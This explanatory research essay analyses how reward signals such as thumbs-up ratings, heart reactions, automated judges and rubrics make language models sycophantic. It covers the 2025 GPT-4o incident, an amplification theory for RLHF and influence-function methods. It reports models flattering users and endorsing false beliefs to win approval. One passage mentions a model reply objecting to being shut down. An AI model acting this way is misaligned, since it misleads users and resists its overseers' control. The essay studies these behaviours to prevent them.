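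On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first post about the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

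ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The April update added these ratings to the reward signals OpenAI already used for reinforcement learning. Unlike a preference label, a thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another. A parent who believes that Mercury has the shortest day may well approve of a reply that agrees, and the system records the approval even though the parent never saw a reply that corrects the mistake.

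OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The primary signal did not have to change for this to happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{user}}$$

and, to take invented numbers, the main signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement while the user signal scores agreement 2 points above the correction. With $w = 0.3$ the correction still wins by 0.4 points. With $w = 0.6$ agreement wins by 0.2, and the policy learns to agree. Several small changes that each push in the same direction could cross that line together, although each had looked harmless on its own. OpenAI had in fact assessed the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial.

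OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and its other offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval at the expense of accuracy will score better on such ratings, so this part of the review could not have caught the fault.

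OpenAI doesn't say in either post how heavily it weighted the thumbs reward, how much sycophancy increased, or how much each change contributed. It also doesn't report retraining the model without that reward. It calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that the changes "may have played a part". Since the earlier version was less sycophantic, something in the update must have caused the increase. The ratings are a plausible cause, but the public evidence doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

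### What a reaction reward does at known weights

Meta has published numbers for a similar reward. In Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the signal is the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, with hearts artificially raised to 10% of them, to predict the probability $p$ that a response in a given conversation gets a heart. Its loss for one example is

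$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. In the Bradley–Terry loss, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out, but here nothing does. The classifier can lower its loss by learning which kinds of conversation attract hearts, and then give a high score to any response that looks as if it came from one.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in the reward, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 model received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the 0.3 model 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

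The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When optimization went too far, the model also added farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so a classifier trained on those hearts could easily end up rewarding goodbyes.

The classifier predicted hearts well. Over ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. But hearts turned out to be a poor thing to maximize. Han and colleagues showed that even a small weight on user reactions can change an assistant's tone, which makes OpenAI's account more believable. They did not measure sycophancy, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the assistant became more likely to endorse false claims.

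*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta project on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, treated such signals more cautiously. The team tested models of five user reactions but kept only those for a thumbs-up and a decision to continue the conversation, and used these only to select responses for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators, because user reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the share of responses with positive sentiment still rose from about 45% to 60% over fifteen versions. Replacing users with annotators may not help much if the annotators' instructions also favour pleasing the user.

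### Automated judges

An automated judge is a language model that takes a prompt, one or more responses and a set of instructions, then returns a choice or a grade. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three such judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) which response was better in each of their 100 sycophancy pairs, without mentioning agreeableness in the instructions. The judges chose the agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. A developer who had replaced human raters with these judges would have created a much stronger incentive to please. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

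The written criteria can add an incentive of their own. The Meta study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, under different grading instructions, or *rubrics*. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, here eight, and training compares them with one another. An automated judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, graded each response from 1 to 5 against the rubric, and the grade was converted to a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1. GRPO then computes each response's *advantage*:

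$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

Suppose two of eight replies agree that Mercury has the shortest day and six correct the parent. If the judge gives the agreeing replies a 5 and the corrections a 3, their advantages are about +1.7 and −0.6. If the agreeing replies get a 4 instead, the advantages are the same, because dividing by $s$ removes the size of the gap. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for agreement can therefore push the policy as hard as a judge with a strong one, as long as the replies don't differ in other ways that affect the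 grade.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and used two rubrics for each. They instructed the judge to prioritize the value in the *emphasized* rubric and its opposite in the *suppressed* rubric. None of the emphasized rubrics mentions sycophancy, but many describe sycophantic behaviour. For example, the one for social harmony favours avoiding contentious corrections even if the user has the facts wrong. Including a neutral baseline, there were 41 training runs that differed only in the rubric. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the runs did not use the human preference labels.

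The researchers then gave each trained model 3,328 test messages and used their validity-aware grader to find inappropriate agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the average rate of such agreement was 39.88% with the emphasized rubrics and 36.93% with the suppressed ones, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The emphasized version had the higher rate for all 20 values. If the rubrics made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in a million tries. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

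Only the rubric differed within each pair, so this is a retraining test and gives stronger evidence of a cause than the GPT-4o case does. The effect is small considering how explicitly some of the rubrics reward agreement. Under the "user compliance" rubric, for example, the judge is instructed to favour responses that never push back. Longer training might have produced a larger effect. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

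The gap is also larger than it would be in a comparison with ordinary grading, because most of the suppressed rubrics directly reward correction. The suppressed rubric for user compliance, for example, favours responses that correct misconceptions and disagree with a mistaken user. The rate under the neutral baseline was 37.89%, about 2 points lower than when a value was emphasized and about 1 point higher than when it was suppressed.

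### What the selection of values does to the claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked the 20 values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. They started with 3,602 value labels from earlier research on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI systems. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight, and 2,072 values passed. The researchers narrowed these to 200 by combining the rating with how common each value was.

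Claude then considered 20 scenarios for each remaining value, each with a sycophantic response and an appropriate one, and predicted which response a judge devoted to that value would choose. For 90 values, it predicted the sycophantic response at least 85% of the time. The researchers kept the top 50 and chose 20 of them that covered a range of themes.

A search like this is a good way to test whether a well-meant criterion can make a model more sycophantic, and the training runs show that it can. But it doesn't measure how often the criteria that developers actually use have this effect.

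The numbers from the search also deserve some caution. The prompt for the scenario test told Claude that one response in each pair was more sycophantic and described how the value was supposed to encourage sycophancy. Even "safety", the lowest of the 200 values, scored 55%. In the first stage, 2,072 of 3,602 values passed based on one model's ratings of their names and descriptions, and nobody has compared those ratings with human ones.

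To see what happens without the search, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the training with 20 values drawn at random. This time the direction of the effect depended on the value. Emphasizing "self-expression" or "context-awareness" led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasizing "data responsibility" or "realistic expectations" led to less. This is easy to understand from the rubrics. The one that emphasizes data responsibility penalizes responses that validate false information to please the user, and the one that suppresses it rewards going along with the user's beliefs.

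A developer could therefore catch some of these problems before training by checking a rubric's instructions to the judge for cases where the user is wrong. The random draw also doesn't estimate real-world risk, because developers don't choose criteria at random. Neither set of 20 criteria included helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and which Claude had rated high-risk.

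## How a small bias in comparisons grows during optimization

Raters choosing between two responses pick the more agreeable one somewhat more than half the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia analyze how this preference affects a model trained on it. The effect depends on how often the model agreed before this training, how much higher the reward model scores agreement than correction, and how strongly training optimizes for high scores. Under strong optimization, a modest bias can turn occasional agreement into the model's usual response.

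According to the theory, preference training can either increase or decrease sycophancy. If the reward model favours correction, the same mathematics implies that sycophancy falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, likewise interprets the paper as showing that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons.

### The optimized policy

For a prompt $x$, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

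$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the new policy's responses. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so $\beta$ measures optimization pressure. It is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the DPO formulas above.

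*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, then set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. The result is that $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ equals $\beta r(x,y)$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Taking exponentials gives

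$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

DPO starts from this relation, with $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ as the weight on each response. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the weight as the evidence. This kind of optimization can make a response more or less common, but it can't produce one that the base policy would never write.

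### When agreement becomes more common

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w = e^{\beta r}$ be the response's weight. The new policy's rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages over the base policy's responses. Subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}[A]$, gives the change:

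$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, w)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore rises exactly when the base policy's agreeing responses tend to have higher weights than its other responses. The same formula works for any other bounded trait, such as the amount of praise in a response.

Because $A$ takes only two values, the result has a simpler form. Let $p$ be the base policy's rate of agreement, $m_1$ the average weight of agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average weight of correcting ones. Then

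$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $p^*$ is the rate after optimization. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two average weights.

Suppose that before preference training, the assistant agrees with the parent that Mercury has the shortest day in 20% of its responses, and that raters prefer the agreeing response to a correction in 60% of comparisons. This win rate is close to the 59% measured in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although those figures include many claims that were true. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections another, $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.375, so the assistant agrees 27% of the time.

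| Optimization pressure $\beta$ | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. The last row corresponds to a DPO penalty of 0.1 at the theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that the effect nearly disappears when the base policy is confident regardless of what the user believes. The right-hand column shows the same pattern at low pressure, where a model that rarely endorsed the false belief before optimization still rarely does so afterward. Under strong pressure, though, a low starting rate only delays the growth. Two models trained with the same reward model can therefore end up with very different rates of sycophancy, depending on what they learned earlier.

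When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the *reward tilt*, the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, when the true rise is 7.3. At $\beta = 5$ it gives 32 points instead of 45. Under weak optimization, one can therefore predict the direction of change from the sign of the tilt alone. For a whole set of prompts, what matters is the average of $p(1-p)\Delta$, so a few prompts with a large tilt and an undecided model can outweigh many on which correction scores slightly higher.

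### From raters' choices to reward tilt

Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can directly show a preference for one over the other. For each such *mixed pair*, let $P$ be the probability that raters choose the agreeing response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measure the raters' bias by the average log-odds,

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

taken over mixed pairs of the base policy's responses. If the reward model reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly, the difference between its two scores equals the log-odds for every pair. Averaging over the pairs then gives $\Delta = B$, so the reward tilt is positive exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

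This link requires unlimited comparison data and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Raters' choices must also fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer the first response to the second at odds of 2 to 1, and the second to the third at 3 to 1, they must prefer the first to the third at 6 to 1.

Real preferences can break that rule. In one counterexample in the paper, raters usually prefer an agreeing response to correction A, correction A to correction B, and correction B to the agreeing response. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score than the corrections, with a tilt of −0.07.

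When the fit is imperfect, there is still a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error in the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The denominator comes from the slope of the log-odds curve, $1/(P(1-P))$, which becomes very large as $P$ approaches 0 or 1. A small error in a probability near either end can therefore mean a large error in reward.

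For biases of the size that researchers have measured, the guarantee applies only if the reward model is quite accurate. With raters at 60% and all probabilities between 10% and 90%, the model's average error must be below 3.6 percentage points to ensure a positive tilt. With a larger error, the tilt may still be positive, but confirming this requires measuring it in the reward model itself.

### A majority for agreement can still give a negative tilt

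Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They still win 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds, however, are

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.365 - 0.460 = -0.095$$

and so the reward tilt is negative. On the log-odds scale, one near-certain loss outweighs eleven narrow wins. A count of how often raters chose the agreeable response, such as the win–loss gap in the Meta study, therefore doesn't determine the sign of the tilt.

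A negative tilt determines the direction of change only under weak optimization. Under stronger optimization, the outcome depends on which responses caused the lopsided comparisons.

Agreement can rise or fall during training even when the tilt and the overall win rate are the same. If a tenth of the agreeing responses are absurd and raters almost always reject them, training quickly makes those responses rare and promotes the other nine-tenths. Agreement starts at 20%, falls very slightly while $\beta$ is below about 0.1, then rises to 25% at $\beta = 1$. If instead a tenth of the corrections are so good that they beat agreement 99% of the time, training promotes those corrections, and agreement falls to 2% at $\beta = 1$.

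Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove the general point with a similar construction, in which rare responses with very high rewards reverse the direction of change as $\beta$ grows. Auditors of a reward model should therefore check the highest-scoring responses of each kind as well as the average scores.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To measure tilt, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, the test set of Sharma and colleagues, which draws on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?"

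For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing responses with an instruction that made supporting the user the top priority, and 64 correcting responses with one that made factual accuracy the top priority. They then compared the two groups' average rewards.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, but on the rest, optimization would push towards the user's mistake.

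The instructions may have affected the result. The instruction to agree with the user also told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those responses more assertive. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, and they point out that reward models may favour an assertive or encouraging style regardless of accuracy. The theorems also average over responses the base policy would write without these instructions, which differ from the ones tested.

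Some of the prompts may not involve a false belief. In one of the paper's templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the paper's three randomly chosen sample prompts asks for the assistant's favourite colour. The 30–40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often these reward models favour sycophancy.

### Does the tilt predict what happens?

The next experiment used best-of-N sampling, in which a larger N means more optimization pressure. For this method, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove another covariance formula. The change in agreement is

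$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where $U$ is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. A response that outscores 90% of the others has a $U$ of 0.9. Raising $U$ to the power $N-1$ leaves substantial weight only on responses near the top.

The formula depends only on the rank of each reward, whereas in the KL-regularized case the size of the gap matters. If every agreeing response scored even slightly above every correction, a policy that agrees 20% of the time would agree 36% of the time with N = 2 and 83% with N = 8. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so the effect is smaller.

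The researchers divided the prompts by whether their measured tilt was positive or negative, then applied best-of-N to a different model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with negative tilt. The average over instructed responses from one model thus predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary responses.

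This check is useful but not a demanding one. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, so it would probably favour agreement on roughly the same prompts both times. The experiment also starts from finished reward models and doesn't measure raters' log-odds on these prompts, so it doesn't test the link from raters to reward.

The Llama model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the theory, but the measured tilt favoured correction on most prompts, so its sign alone doesn't explain the overall increase. Large increases on a minority of prompts could explain it, as could a difference between the reward used to train the model and the rewards the researchers measured.

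### When learning carries over between prompts

The theorems assume that training on one prompt has no effect on responses to others. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one can change how it responds to another.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a covariance formula that includes such effects. Let $\omega$ be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and let $s$ be its score for some trait. The trait's average level changes by $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. It holds for any training step, even if the policy is far from its optimum, as long as each response's trait score stays the same.

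To test this on sycophancy, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO. Each prompt included an answer that someone had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's final answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs from 10% to 90%. The researchers then tested each model with wrong suggestions and measured how much its answer changed when the suggestion changed.

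Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended training with almost no tendency to follow wrong ones. Random suggestions would be right 25% of the time, since each question had four options. At higher accuracies, some models learned to follow almost every wrong suggestion. This happened in one of three runs at 50% accuracy, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. A control trained without suggestions answered 99% of the arithmetic test questions correctly.

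In this experiment, following a wrong suggestion never earned a reward and always scored worse than answering correctly, so the tilt on training prompts with wrong suggestions favoured correction. Some models still became sycophantic, presumably because following suggestions had earned rewards on the many prompts where the suggestions were right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest treating reward bias on checkable tasks as a fault in how the reward is specified. Here the checker was correct, and the problem came from how often the suggestions in the training prompts were right.

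The covariance estimates came within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy, averaged over runs. Computing them requires the model both before and after each update, so they don't forecast where training will lead, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also treats prompts separately, so it doesn't cover the finding by Blank and colleagues that DPO can spread sycophantic agreement through neutral preference data.

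### A penalty that cancels the amplification

If the reward favours agreement on a prompt with a false belief, a developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia calculate the smallest penalty that stops optimization from raising the rate of agreement:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

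Subtracting $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, which lowers their average weight from $m_1$ to $m_0$, so optimization leaves the odds of agreement unchanged. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.5$ at every $\beta$, exactly the advantage the raters' bias created. If optimization would reduce agreement even without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

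The policy trained with the penalty is provably the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The penalty shifts probability from agreeing responses to correcting ones without changing the relative probabilities within either group. It doesn't reduce sycophancy the model already had, so a model that agreed with the parent 20% of the time before training still does afterward.

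The researchers do not test this correction. Using it requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to identify prompts whose stated belief is false, since the formula applies only to those prompts. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief just by what it leaves out. A policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the researchers propose a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on individual prompts.

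*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) provides evidence that penalties can reduce sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's activations, to give each response a sycophancy score. They subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward and used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to choose feedback on 300 poems. As N grew, the feedback depended more on whether the user liked the poem under the original reward, but less under the penalized one.

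Papadatos and Freedman chose the size of their penalty by a rule of thumb and left its effect on general performance to later work. Their experiment therefore supports penalizing sycophancy, but not the claim that the calculated penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

Penalties on individual responses may fail when the training data contain almost nothing to penalize. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to stop DPO from making the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more sycophantic. Adjusting the rewards of individual examples and filtering the data worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less from the preference pairs overall. An automated judge had found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples,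 and Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need some visible sign of the behaviour in the data.

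## How influence functions estimate the effect of one training example

Searching preference data for sycophantic text can miss pairs that look harmless but may push a model towards agreement. Influence functions instead score each example by estimating how the trained model would differ if that example had counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

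### From a small change in weight to a formula

Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. Suppose we give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters $\theta^*(\epsilon)$ now minimize $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes with respect to every parameter) is zero:

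$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. We can solve this for the change in the parameters, then use the chain rule to find the effect on any quantity $f$ that varies smoothly with them:

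$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, which with the minus sign gives the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in the parameters. The change is small where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place, and large where the loss is nearly flat. For example, suppose the curvature is 0.24 for a reward model's weight on agreement but only 0.02 for its weight on flattery, because few pairs differ in flattery. The same push then moves the flattery weight twelve times as far. Finally, $\nabla f$ measures how much the parameter change affects the quantity of interest.

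Removing an example means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. The quantity $f$ might be the log-probability of a sycophantic reply, or a reward model's loss on trusted comparisons, which Min and colleagues use to detect sycophantic labels. A positive score means that the example makes the reply more likely if $f$ is the log-probability, and that it makes the reward model worse on the trusted comparisons if $f$ is the loss. Some later methods replace the test example with a direction in the model's activations.

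### A reward model with one weight

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter $w$, the number of points it adds when a response agrees with the user. It is trained on ten pairs, each with one agreeing response and one correction. Raters preferred the agreeing response in six pairs and the correction in four. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, which gives $w = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. The curvature there is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$.

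The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for each pair that favours agreement and +0.6 for each that favours correction. The gradients of the six pro-agreement pairs and four pro-correction pairs sum to zero because the loss is at its minimum. With $f = w$, removing one pro-agreement pair should change the weight by $-\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{0.4}{0.24}$, or −0.167. Retraining on the remaining five pro-agreement and four pro-correction pairs gives a weight of $\ln(5/4)$, or 0.223, so the actual change is −0.182.

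| Pairs removed | Predicted change in $w$ | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One favouring agreement | −0.167 | −0.182 |
| One favouring correction | +0.25 | +0.288 |
| Three favouring agreement | −0.5 | −0.693 |

The estimates for single pairs are too small mainly because they use the curvature of ten pairs when only nine remain. With thousands of pairs, this error would be negligible. The error for removing a group can stay large, because the formula adds up the individual effects. It predicts that removing all six pro-agreement pairs would change $w$ by −1, but training on the four corrections alone would push $w$ down without limit.

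A pro-correction pair has more influence than a pro-agreement pair because the model gives the pro-correction label a probability of only 40%. In general, the better a reward model fits a pair, the smaller that pair's gradient. The six pro-agreement pairs make this model reward agreement, yet each has a lower influence score than a pro-correction pair. Many pairs can together produce a preference even if none of them has a high score individually.

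### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Min and colleagues trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a language model and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The reward model still had 42 million trainable parameters, so the full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up 7 petabytes at four bytes per entry.

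The formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector. Researchers usually compute $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ once for each quantity they want to explain, then multiply it by each training example's gradient. An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the product by repeatedly correcting an estimate, often over thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

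Faster methods usually begin by replacing the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix* $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. Adding a small number $\lambda$, called *damping*, to each diagonal entry ensures that the matrix has an inverse. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) warns that the discarded curvature may matter for influence estimates even if training algorithms work without it.

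The best-known method has a long name, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or *EK-FAC*. It makes the matrix manageable in three steps:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its block alone has 280 trillion entries.
2. The gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at the layer's output. If these two are statistically independent, the block factors into a matrix $A$ for the inputs and a matrix $S$ for the output gradients. Together they have only 34 million entries, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the block.
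3. Since the two are not really independent, EK-FAC uses $A$ and $S$ only to choose a set of axes, then measures the average squared gradient along each axis directly.

If the columns of $Q$ are those axes and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the measured values, the result for one layer is

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Q^\top$$

so inversion only requires dividing by each diagonal entry.

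*DataInf*, which Min and colleagues use, takes a different shortcut. It approximates the Hessian by an average of $vv^\top$ over the training examples, where $v$ is an example's gradient, and then replaces the inverse of that average with the average of the inverses:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{v}\left(I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lambda + v^\top v}\right)$$

Each term needs only dot products between gradients, but the swap introduces an error. In the one-weight model with negligible damping, the true inverse curvature is $1/0.24$, or 4.17, while DataInf gives $0.6/0.16 + 0.4/0.36$, or 4.86. This makes every influence 17% too large but does not change the ranking. In a model with many parameters, the error differs by direction and can change the ranking.

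The gradients also take up a lot of space. Each one in Min and colleagues' reward model occupies 160 megabytes, so the gradients for all 15,000 training pairs take up 2.4 terabytes. To compress each gradient, they shuffle its entries, apply a random projection and add up the values in equal-sized bins. This shrinks it to 256 kilobytes and approximately preserves its dot products with the others, which are all that DataInf needs.

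### Influence on pre-trained language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model it had been applied to before was a vision model with 300 million parameters. Computing gradients for the whole pre-training corpus would have taken as much compute as pre-training, so for most experiments they searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences. They also compressed the gradients of the replies they wanted to explain, which let them process dozens of replies in one pass through the data.

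In one of those replies, an assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal.

Influence was spread unevenly over many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. An influence score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. If sycophantic replies follow the same pattern, searching for a few documents that caused them would be misguided.

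Grosse and colleagues also warn that their results concern only pre-trained models. The scores indicate which sequences helped make a reply part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning. In the case of the parent and the planets, influential web pages might help explain why the model can write "You're right, it's Mercury" at all, but they couldn't explain why the finished assistant chose that reply over a correction, since later training may have changed the relative probability of the two. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes the work, named fine-tuning as a direction for further research.

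### Following influence through fine-tuning

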